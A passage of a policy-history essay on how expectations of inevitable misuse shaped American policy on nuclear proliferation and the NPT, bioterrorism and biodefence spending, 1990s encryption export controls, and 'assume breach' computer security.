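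Policy nevertheless moved in the committee's direction. In June 1965 Johnson told the arms control agency to draw up a programme to prevent further spread. His government gradually dropped the MLF and offered West Germany a voice in NATO's nuclear planning instead. This removed the main Soviet objection to a treaty. In June 1966, as evidence grew that India might build a bomb, Johnson told his advisers that others would "undoubtedly follow" if it did. American and Soviet negotiators reached a tentative agreement by the end of the year, and governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968.

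Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1966 promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help other states get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspection of their civilian nuclear programmes. The committee had also proposed a ban on underground tests and deep cuts in American and Soviet missiles and bombers, but neither happened in the 1960s.

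The committee's influence is hard to judge. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) that the committee's proposals led to the NPT. But Ireland had already won United Nations support for such an agreement in 1961, and Kennedy's officials had begun talks with the Soviet Union. Krepon also describes the dispute as pitting the State Department against the Pentagon and the arms control agency. The division is less clear in the papers, since one of the strongest arguments for prevention came from within the State Department and McNamara changed sides.

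Miller believes that American policy changed when it did because officials feared that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own, and he compares this with two other explanations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that both superpowers wanted to keep control of their allies, having seen France and China become more independent once they had the bomb. Dane Swango argues that the treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany and India. Miller accepts that both motives were present, but replies that officials had known about allied independence for years without giving up nuclear sharing, and that they feared an Indian bomb largely because other countries might follow.

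The timing supports Miller, although analysts changed their minds more slowly than policymakers. Deccan Herald quotes an intelligence estimate from October 1964, the month of the Chinese test, in which analysts thought an Indian bomb could cause a problem with Pakistan but foresaw nothing similar elsewhere within ten years.

### Did the fear defeat itself?

Miller went further in an earlier article, *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), arguing that more countries reacted to China's nuclear test than many scholars believe. Those scholars dismiss the domino theory because only India built an arsenal in response. Miller argues that the other countries stopped short of doing so largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to prevent it. If he is right, the forecast of a chain reaction helped prevent one.

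The CIA estimate of June 1963, made before American policy changed, was fairly accurate. Analysts expected China to succeed and Israel to try, were unsure about Sweden, and thought the other five countries would probably hold back. All five held back for the next ten years, and India, one of the five, tested a bomb in the eleventh. The new policy therefore isn't needed to explain why Canada, Italy or Japan had no bomb in 1973. Analysts had already listed opposition at home or abroad, cost, and the lack of a strong motive as likely reasons.

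Cost was the weakest of these. The analysts estimated that a country with enough industry could reach its first test for $140–180 million and then make one or two small bombs a year for $20–30 million. A force that could threaten the Soviet Union was much more expensive, and France had already spent $2.5 billion. That expense may have put off European countries that saw no use for a token arsenal. But Canada and West Germany could have paid for a bomb more easily than China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which built one.

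Security guarantees explain more. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and both alliances predated the fear that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. India had no such guarantee. However, Sweden gave up pursuing the bomb despite staying out of NATO, while Pakistan built one despite its Cold War alliance with Washington. American officials also used guarantees to limit nuclear spread after 1964, when they strengthened their assurances to Japan, so the success of guarantees partly supports Miller's explanation as well as competing with it.

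Domestic politics and low demand probably mattered most in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Every Canadian party opposed a national weapons programme. The analysts found deep reluctance in Japan, and in West Germany they found public opposition and a treaty pledge not to make nuclear weapons. Most governments that could have built a bomb didn't want one enough to start, so Kennedy's forecast was probably too high from the beginning, regardless of later US policy.

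Miller's case is stronger for countries that were undecided. The National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012) describes a mid-1960s estimate that India had a better than even chance of soon building a bomb. If that estimate was accurate, American pressure is one possible reason India took several more years. But the same analysts wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build weapons, so their estimate for India may have been wrong too.

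The Middle East is a difficult case for the domino theory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that no chain reaction followed Israel's bomb, although rivals surrounded the country. The CIA's analysts had expected Egypt to try to match Israel, but they thought it couldn't build a bomb on its own for at least ten years. A government may fail to match a rival's bomb because it has no way to get one, even if it badly wants to.

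### The treaty as evidence

A treaty that restrained nobody might have much the same record as the NPT, because governments that didn't want the bomb had little to lose by signing, and those that did want it could refuse. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons, and North Korea withdrew before its first test. Nearly every other country has joined and has no nuclear weapons.

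Sweden provides better evidence that the treaty had some effect. In 1963 the CIA's analysts thought that Sweden's decision on whether to build nuclear weapons would depend largely on how far the weapons had spread. They also predicted that an agreement would strengthen existing domestic opposition to the bomb and discourage even some governments that refused to sign. Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons and signed the treaty in 1968. This fits the prediction, although Swedish opponents of the bomb might have won without a treaty.

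Other measures reinforced the treaty. In a talk on his research, Miller attributed much of the later decline in the spread of nuclear weapons to the threat of American sanctions, which became credible in the 1970s and worked mainly on countries that depended on the United States. The usual examples are South Korea and Taiwan, which both stopped weapons work under American pressure. If Miller is right, the fear of 1964 mattered partly because it committed Washington to a goal that it later found better ways to pursue.

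### Likely, but stoppable

The records support a limited lesson. Gilpatric and the arms control agency thought that nuclear weapons would likely spread widely but that governments could still prevent it, and they used this belief to argue for much stronger restriction. They saw spread as almost certain without action, and the deadline made their argument more urgent.

There is less evidence about people who thought that nobody could stop the spread. The committee's first option, which would have meant choosing which countries got weapons and on what terms, was partly for them. Rusk was somewhat pessimistic about prevention, as he doubted that the leaders of India and Japan would accept having no answer to a Chinese bomb. But he and Ball, the option's best-known sympathisers, also wanted to keep allies loyal, and might have favoured sharing weapons even if they had been confident that a ban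 would work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has warned, about Iran, that calling wide spread unavoidable could become self-fulfilling by giving Iran's neighbours an excuse to seek weapons. That could happen, but the American papers of the 1960s don't provide an example.

### Material that is hard to make

Prevention also had the physical advantage Danzig described, since the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb is hard to make. By 1963 natural uranium was no longer scarce, and countries without nuclear weapons had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction. The committee expected all industrial countries to have material for a bomb eventually. But a country that chose plutonium still needed a suitable reactor and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

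Countries that supplied enriched fuel or heavy water could impose conditions on buyers. Two of the three large reactors that Italy was building needed enriched fuel, which Italy could buy only if it accepted controls against military use. India's most useful reactor for making plutonium depended on heavy water from the United States, which came with similar conditions. The analysts expected India to make enough of its own heavy water to escape those controls in about two years, so the conditions could delay military use but might not prevent it. Nuclear plants were also hard to hide. The analysts had seen photographs of a Chinese site with what they took to be a small reactor, and they calculated that it could make plutonium for no more than two bombs a year.

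Nuclear comparisons are weaker for biology and AI because anyone who has a microbe or a computer program can copy it without scarce material. The number of actors also differs. Rostow's advice was practical because American diplomats had to influence only about a dozen known governments. They could offer India a larger role at the United Nations, but nobody can make such an offer to an unidentified attacker.

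## How did expectations of bioterrorism shape American policy?

From the late 1990s, many American officials expected terrorists to use biological weapons, which are much harder to restrict than nuclear ones. Partly because of this expectation, Congress spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence, including vaccines and drugs for use after an attack. The government also cited the threat in arguing for the invasion of Iraq, which it presented as a way to prevent such an attack.

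### Warnings before 2001

Leitenberg traces the warnings to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, argued that advances in microbiology and their spread around the world were making biological weapons more dangerous. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that the cult had also tried to make biological agents. In November 1997 the secretary of defence, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington. Congress began funding a national stockpile of medicines soon afterwards. Around the same time, government auditors repeatedly pointed out that nobody had comprehensively assessed the threat.

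Officials also believed that more and more states were developing biological weapons. They counted four such programmes in 1972, ten by 1989 and thirteen by July 2001. They later removed several countries, and by 2008 the count was about six. Leitenberg concludes that the number had probably been flat all along. This is plausible, since the later estimates drew on more intelligence, but agencies could also miss programmes. Danzig notes that a Soviet programme employing thousands of people escaped notice for almost two decades.

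### Dark Winter

In June 2001, four organisations ran an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base in which former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, describes a first case in Oklahoma City and spread to 25 states and 15 other countries within 13 days. Near the end there were some 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the country was running out of vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a University of Minnesota news report. The shortage was realistic, because the United States had between 7 and 12 million doses and new production would have taken at least two years.

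The speed of the epidemic was more debatable. The organisers cited European outbreaks in which one patient could infect 10 to 20 others. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed that each patient would infect three. If 100 people are infected at first and nobody intervenes, the third round of transmission adds 2,700 cases at three infections per patient and 100,000 at ten.

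Meltzer and his colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that quarantine and vaccination together could hold such an outbreak to about 4,200 cases. This required health workers to isolate a quarter of patients each day and vaccination to cut transmission by at least a third. Past outbreaks had typically taken about 2,155 doses per case to stop, which comes to about 9 million doses for 4,200 cases. Meltzer and his colleagues thought a stockpile of 40 million doses should be adequate.

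The Dark Winter exercise began with an attack, so it couldn't show that one was likely. This starting point also drew attention to response capacity, because restriction had already failed in the scenario. The findings were about hospitals with no spare capacity, agencies that couldn't coordinate, and the difficulty of dealing with the press. A month later, Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

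### The anthrax letters and the money

Letters containing anthrax, posted in September and October 2001, made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Leitenberg reports that Vice President Dick Cheney's office then became the driving force behind the administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. The Dark Winter exercise had influenced Cheney, who reportedly thought he might soon be a victim. The claim about his office rests on one unnamed former official, so it is weaker evidence than the published record of spending.

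Congress had provided almost $30 billion within four years. Leitenberg counted $57 billion authorised by early 2009 to defend against biological weapons and prevent their use. In a later chapter of *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg put the amount appropriated since the letters at $64 billion and expected about $7 billion a year to continue. Congress can authorise money without appropriating it, so these totals aren't exactly comparable.

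Leitenberg compares this spending with the roughly 1.5 million Americans who die each year from cancer, tobacco, obesity and infections caught in hospital. Bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century and five in the years he covers. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because, just as people buy fire insurance without having had a fire, governments can have reason to prepare for a rare catastrophe that has caused few past deaths.

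Leitenberg's comparison with influenza is much better, because a flu pandemic is also a rare catastrophe and several had already happened. By his account, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would get $1.76 billion for biodefence research in the 2006 budget and spend $120 million on influenza. In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter objecting that research grants favoured microbes of interest to biodefence over common causes of disease.

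A break-even calculation shows how much the case for biodefence spending depends on natural disease. Suppose that spending $7 billion a year would halve the loss from an anthrax attack costing $26 billion, about the high estimate that DHS has cited for 100,000 people exposed. The spending would pay for itself only if such attacks would otherwise happen about every two years. If it would also cut the loss from a $10 trillion pandemic by 5 per cent, one such pandemic every 70 years would be enough to justify it.

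### Vaccinating against a disease that no longer exists

The government bought enough smallpox vaccine for nearly everyone. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis*, a paper on vaccinated troops, reports a supply of over 290 million doses. Vaccinating people before an attack was much harder than buying the vaccine.

President Bush announced the smallpox vaccination campaign on 13 December 2002. Vaccination would be compulsory for selected troops and voluntary for civilians. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an expert review that the CDC requested, describes three stages. About 500,000 members of medical and public health teams would be vaccinated first, within 30 days. Up to 10 million other health and emergency workers would follow, and then any members of the public who insisted.

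Civilian smallpox vaccinations began on 24 January 2003. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) found that by the tenth week the campaign had reached about 6 per cent of its first target, and that eight states accounted for about half of those people. The campaign eventually vaccinated just under 40,000 people, or 8 per cent of the first target. In August 2004 clinics vaccinated five people. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, had vaccinated 365,000 by April 2003.

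Fear of side effects was a major reason the smallpox vaccination campaign faltered. Two civilian women and a man in the military programme died of heart attacks in March 2003, soon after being vaccinated, and weekly vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 to fewer than 1,500. Later research found no more deaths than would be expected by chance. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) also found no rise in cardiac deaths after the city vaccinated more than six million people.

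Heart inflammation, however, was a real side effect. *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*, a literature review, reports 5.5 cases per 10,000 among 37,901 vaccinated civilians, or about 21 people. Most cases were mild and nobody died, but 43 per cent of the patients went to hospital. At the same rate, vaccinating 10 million workers would have caused about 5,500 cases.

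Whether vaccinating workers before an attack was worth the risk depended on how likely an attack was. In the 1960s the smallpox vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients, so vaccinating 10 million workers might have killed ten. If vaccinating them would save 1,000 lives in an attack, the expected number of lives saved would exceed the expected deaths from the vaccine whenever the chance of an attack was above 1 per cent. But President Bush had said only that the government had no information that a release was imminent, and officials kept the national security assessment behind the policy secret.

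The Institute of Medicine concluded that officials never fully explained their reasons and that health workers stayed away because they were sceptical. In surveys in late 2002, between 61 and 73 per cent of emergency and other health workers had said they were willing to be vaccinated, so many of them probably later changed their minds. An official who treats an attack as certain may see no need to estimate its probability, but a nurse needs that estimate to decide whether to accept the vaccine's known risk to her heart.

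The benefit of the smallpox vaccination campaign is unknown. Nobody released the virus, and the Institute of Medicine found no systematic assessment of how well prepared the country was afterwards. A few thousand vaccinated workers might have been enough to start vaccinating everyone else in an emergency, but the government never said how many it needed.

### Project BioShield

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone caught. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, was meant to give them one. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that companies would know the government could pay for a finished product.

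The largest early contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian firm that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. VaxGen ran into technical problems, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving any doses. The firm would have been paid mainly on delivery, so it had to finance years of development itself. Congress responded by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which can pay companies while they are still developing a product.

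BioShield eventually built up stockpiles of an older anthrax vaccine, treatments for anthrax and botulism, and a safer smallpox vaccine for people who can't take the standard one. These would be valuable after an attack involving one of those diseases, but they provide little of what Wildavsky meant by resilience.

### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

The belief also supported the most aggressive form of prevention. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Cheney heard in November 2001 about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1 per cent chance of this, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The attribution depends on Suskind's sources. Although the case was nuclear, the reasoning applies to any weapon.

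Officials who act as if misuse were certain, while admitting that it probably isn't, can spend far too much on preventing it. Suppose that an attack would cost $1 trillion. Removing a 1 per cent chance of it is worth $10 billion, but an official who treats it as certain would pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times too much. Spending a smaller multiple of the $10 billion might be defensible if the loss were irrecoverable.

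The rule that a 1 per cent chance should be treated as a certainty also leads to contradictory conclusions when acting carries its own risks. In October 2002 the CIA told the Senate that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, seemed unwilling for the moment to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons, but might help terrorists do so if he thought an invasion was unavoidable. If there was a 1 per cent chance that he would give terrorists such a weapon in peacetime, there was surely also a 1 per cent chance that an invasion would make him do it. The rule would therefore require the United States both to invade and not to invade.

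In a June 2002 speech that Danzig quotes, Bush said the gravest danger lay where radicalism met technology, because even weak states and small groups could gain "catastrophic power to strike great nations". The administration argued that Iraq might pass its weapons to such groups. Leitenberg, citing a senior intelligence official, writes that American agencies had always considered it extremely unlikely that any state would help a group in this way, and he knows of no evidence that it ever happened.

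Officials also made al-Qaeda's efforts sound more advanced than they were. In 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that Osama bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated biological weapons research programme. In 2003 he said bin Laden had a sophisticated capability. The evidence later made public showed a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate trying to buy equipment and cultures, and a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree who spent a few months working on a laboratory near Kandahar. Neither man is known to have obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax.

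Several claims about ricin were wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq, officials said that militants were making it at a camp in the north-east of the country. American forces captured the camp and found no ricin, no materials for making it and no running water. In London, police arrested a group who had 22 castor beans and a recipe. A government laboratory found no ricin in their flat, but an employee mistakenly told the police that it had. Two years later a United Nations group still cited the case, and concluded that a successful attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons seemed "only a matter of time".

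The fear of terrorists with such weapons was central to the public case for war, but it is much less clear that this fear caused the war. The United States had officially favoured removing Saddam since 1998, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Some officials may have sincerely feared such an attack and also found the fear useful. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no evidence that Iraq had kept smallpox.

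American laboratories also faced tighter rules on dangerous microbes, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists. Danzig cites a UN committee's figures that by 2008, 53 states reported measures to secure biological materials, but only 25 checked the reliability of the people who handled them. Officials who feared biological attacks evidently didn't support every measure that might prevent them. In July 2001, a month after Dark Winter, the administration rejected a draft agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American secrets.

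### Did the warnings attract attackers?

Leitenberg's best evidence that the warnings were self-fulfilling is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri said al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Leitenberg connects this remark to Cohen's television appearance.

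Al-Zawahiri's statement is unusually direct evidence. He was writing privately to an ally, so he had little reason to flatter American critics of the warnings. But he may have exaggerated to make his proposal more persuasive, and one sentence can't show what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. A defector later testified that the group had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so it was already interested in weapons that could kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo began its biological work in 1990, well before the warnings peaked.

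The message also shows that the forecast was at most partly self-fulfilling. The warnings may have led to an attempt, but it failed before producing a weapon. Al-Qaeda's first investment in unconventional weapons was at most $4,000, and al-Zawahiri soon called it wasted effort and money. He decided that the group needed to find a specialist, which suggests he had learned for himself that tacit knowledge was important.

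A false warning that a weapon is easy to make might waste an attacker's time, but this protection is unreliable because the warning becomes dangerous if the weapon later becomes easy to make. Officials could avoid much of the problem by explaining why they need vaccines without publicizing how easy an attack would be.

In 2009, Leitenberg predicted that the warnings might bring about a mass-casualty attack "sooner rather than later". No such attack is publicly known to have happened in the seventeen years since. That weakens his forecast as well as those he criticises, including Senator Frist's.

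### Who sent the letters?

The FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters gave a new form to the charge that expectations of bioterrorism were self-fulfilling. Ivins had worked at the army's laboratory for 27 years, so if the FBI was right, the only fatal biological attack in modern American history came from inside the biodefence programme. Investigators suggested that he feared for the future of an anthrax vaccine he worked on and hoped an attack would show how badly the country needed it.

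Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had already spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder unnoticed.

The FBI's scientific case relied on rare genetic variants that linked the anthrax powder to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2009 Danzig described the match as unique. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and that science alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. In 2014 the GAO criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone, and pointed to Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and a misleading sample he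 had submitted.

The letters contained a strain that American laboratories used, and the powder suggested professional training. If Ivins was not the culprit, whoever was might well have come from the same small community. Doubts about him aren't evidence for al-Qaeda, which had failed to obtain a suitable strain. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence of the danger from insiders than of Ivins's guilt.

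The response to the letters enlarged that community. Danzig reports that by 2007 the United States had almost 1,400 high-containment laboratories. More trained workers mean a greater risk from insiders. Spending on preparation can evidently increase the number of people capable of an attack, although better background checks might offset the added risk and the research might save more lives than it endangers.

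### Danzig's case for preparing anyway

Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, accepted the FBI's finding but still considered bioterrorism the gravest terrorist risk. He wrote in 2009 that nobody could calculate whether an attack would come within a month, a year or a decade, but he thought it "more likely than not" that terrorists would eventually turn to biological weapons. Because he gave no deadline, even a very small yearly risk would be enough to make that claim true.

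He had a good explanation for the lack of attacks so far. Terrorists avoid risky methods and imitate successful ones, so most prefer explosives to an unfamiliar biological programme. Hijackings and kidnappings of diplomats had also been rare until a few dramatic successes inspired others. If biological attacks follow the same pattern, decades without one are weak evidence about what would happen after the first success. One attacker could also strike several cities in turn by growing more microbes.

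In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) later extended this into a general argument about planning. Long-term predictions about security usually fail, so governments should expect theirs to fail too. The army designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then had to use them in Iraq, where roadside bombs destroyed them. Systems like BioWatch, which detect only a fixed list of agents, also depend on prediction. Danzig recommends adaptable equipment, factories that can switch products quickly, a variety of competing designs, and delaying some decisions until more is known.

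Danzig's argument for preparation is better than the claim that an attack is certain, because it doesn't depend on any particular forecast. It also counts against much of what the government bought, such as stockpiles of anthrax vaccine, which help only if an attack uses anthrax. But the argument gives no way to decide how much to spend. The future will always be uncertain, so uncertainty alone could justify any budget.

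### The test of COVID-19

Defenders of biodefence spending have long said it would help against natural outbreaks. COVID-19 was the largest test of this claim, and the results were mixed.

The more flexible institutions did well. BARDA financed the development of several COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's, and had the staff and legal powers to do so within weeks. The Pentagon's research agency had supported Moderna's work on mRNA since 2013, partly because the technique might provide quick protection against unknown agents. But the benefit is easy to overstate, because Pfizer and BioNTech took no American money for development, and NIH scientists had learned much of what they needed from research on HIV and earlier coronaviruses.

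The stockpile did badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget over most of the previous decade on anthrax vaccine from one firm, Emergent BioSolutions. Money spent preparing for an anthrax attack wasn't available for masks, which would have helped against many diseases. Emergent also ran the reserve factory that contaminated COVID-19 vaccine.

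Leitenberg's alternative might not have done much better. He wanted an influenza vaccine factory, and a factory built to grow flu virus couldn't easily have made a coronavirus vaccine. Like the planners he criticised, he was preparing for a particular disease. In 2022 mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through the United States, and the safer smallpox vaccine that BioShield had bought worked against it. But the government had let most of its doses expire, so clinics ran short in the first months and the vaccine helped much less than it could have.

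### Belief, shock and money

The expectation of bioterrorism alone produced fairly modest policies. Officials had warned of it for years before 2001, yet annual civilian biodefence spending was still well under $1 billion. Spending rose to several billion after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that autumn. The hijackers used no biological weapon, and the letters killed five people, so the increase reflected a general sense of danger at least as much as new information about what terrorists could do.

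The belief had more influence on what the money bought. The letters can explain the purchases of anthrax vaccine, but nobody had attacked the country with smallpox. Smallpox was prominent because experts had warned about it and exercises like Dark Winter had dramatised it. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine when the organisers of Dark Winter described the shortage, and the supply later grew to more than 290 million. So the expectation of an attack was enough to start the stockpile, and the attacks of 2001 probably explain most of its growth.

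Institutional interests better explain why the spending lasted. Leitenberg describes a coalition of agencies, research institutes, contractors and members of Congress who benefited from the programme and called for more of it. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman said that bioterrorism had become a "cash cow". Leitenberg traces the remark to an article about the Clinton years, so this incentive predates the anthrax letters. A company that profits from anthrax vaccine may be right that the country needs it, but the company's support is weak evidence of that need, because it would probably lobby for the contract either way.

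Careful estimates of the risk had little influence on the initial spending. Congress had provided almost $30 billion by the time DHS completed its first risk assessment in January 2006. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments in April 2004. The first one ranked 28 agents by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its consequences, and relied on expert judgement for many of the likelihoods. A National Academies committee criticised the method in 2008 and urged DHS to model attackers who adapt to defences. Leitenberg objected that such a model would credit terrorists with skills that none had shown.

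## What happened when computer security came to assume breaches?

In computer security, the belief that misuse is inevitable is plainly true, and most attacks are survivable. American federal agencies reported more than 32,000 security incidents in the 2023 fiscal year and classed only 11 of them as major.

Arithmetic shows why some intruders always get in. Suppose that each of an agency's 10,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling for a fraudulent email in a given month. The chance that at least one does is over 99.99 per cent. If training made every employee ten times less likely to be fooled, the chance would still be 63 per cent.

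Security managers took decades to build their plans around the assumption that breaches would happen. The best-known American computer security policy of the 1990s was a restriction that failed.

### Forty bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The FBI warned in a classified 1992 report that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals, and intelligence agencies feared losing access to foreign communications. The government had long treated encryption as a munition, so firms needed a licence to export it. In 1992 it agreed to approve exports of mass-market software quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

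A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, describes how a student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years.

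Even weak encryption would have hampered spies if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, so it can't spend days breaking each one first.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Telephones would contain a strong encryption chip, Clipper, and federal agencies would store a copy of each chip's key for police to use with a court order. The next year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip without giving the government access. Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead. In 1996 the administration offered to let firms export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop systems with recoverable keys.

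### The argument that it would spread anyway

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that encryption and other trends would inevitably erode their ability to intercept communications. They still wanted export controls to delay this erosion, because they valued the extra years.

Software companies drew the opposite conclusion. Their trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones in 1993, and argued that the controls only handed sales to competitors. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, reports that more than 500 foreign companies were making or distributing encryption products by 1999.

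But a product can be available without being widely used. The National Research Council found that most encryption programs on the Internet were separate tools, less convenient than encryption built into ordinary software. A government study in 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Stewart Baker, the National Security Agency's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, later said the agency worried mainly about large companies, because it expected small ones to make mistakes it could exploit. The controls could still delay the use of strong encryption by everyone except determined specialists, who could already get it.

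For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including Baker, to find out why key escrow failed. They conclude that the decisive factor was industry's claim that foreigners would refuse to buy products the American government could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, recalled a general feeling by late 1997 that it was too late to hold back American industry. William Reinsch, who oversaw exports at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, the government preferred them to buy American products it knew something about.

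The witnesses were recalling these events more than 20 years later, and some had reputations to protect. One witness, Richard George of the National Security Agency, thought court rulings on free speech mattered more than industry. Baker also said nobody had looked closely at industry's claim about foreign buyers. The belief that encryption would spread anyway may have persuaded officials partly because it served a powerful industry.

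The export controls outlasted key escrow by about two years. Diffie and Landau attribute the end of the controls to several pressures, including the growth of the Internet, programmers who shared source code across borders, and European governments that distrusted American spying. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. In September 1999, with a House vote approaching on a bill to relax the controls, the administration announced it would lift most of them. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

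### What the controls cost and delayed

The controls delayed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council judged that they had a "nontrivial impact" on its use worldwide, though it thought a general lack of interest in security probably also contributed to the delay. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

Export controls on encryption also weakened security in the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold only the weaker one. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in shops and a weak one as a download, which foreigners could also get. Far more Americans used the downloaded version.

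Estimates of the commercial cost are less reliable. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 projection that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but it was made during a lobbying campaign. The controls didn't prevent online shopping, which was already booming by 1999 (cr.yp.to blog, 2024).

One problem caused by the controls appeared 15 years after they ended. Many programs still contained the old export-grade encryption, and in March 2015 researchers announced an attack, called FREAK, that exploited it. *The New South Wales iVote System (2015)* describes how online voting in an Australian state election was vulnerable to the attack. An attacker could intercept the connection between a voter's browser and a server that the voting site relied on, and request an export-grade key from the server. Many browsers accepted the weak key even though they hadn't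 requested it. An attacker who worked out the matching private key could then alter what the voter's browser received. The server replaced the weak key about every hour, too often for the simplest methods of breaking it, and nobody is known to have used the attack in the election.

The benefits of the delay are less clear. Baker maintains that the agency was right and that criminals and terrorists now misuse strong encryption. But Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that encryption wasn't giving the bureau much trouble in the 1990s. The intelligence gained from unencrypted foreign messages is mostly secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the harm the delay caused.

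In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the episode to argue against sweeping restrictions on new technologies. The episode is good evidence that restricting software is difficult and can do lasting damage. However, encryption mainly protects people, so restricting it directly weakened society's defences. A ban on publishing the genome of a dangerous virus could also hinder defenders, but it wouldn't remove a protection that millions of people use every day.

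### From the network's edge to "assume breach"

For years, organisations protected their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall inspected traffic from outside, while computers inside largely trusted each other. An intruder who got past the firewall, or stole one employee's password, could often move easily from machine to machine.

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a company whose software helps customers manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers used it to break into at least nine U.S. federal agencies. Firewalls failed to stop the code because it came from a trusted supplier.

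Security specialists had been developing an alternative, "assume breach", for over a decade. It means designing a network as if an intruder were already inside. The best-known design based on this idea is zero trust, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* in 2020.

Under NIST's design, a user gains no trust by being on the office network. When an employee tries to open a personnel file, a gateway holds the request while software checks who is asking, whether their laptop has current security updates, and whether they need that file for their job. If these checks pass, the gateway opens a connection only to that file. The system records the request so analysts can look for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant downloading engineering plans at night.

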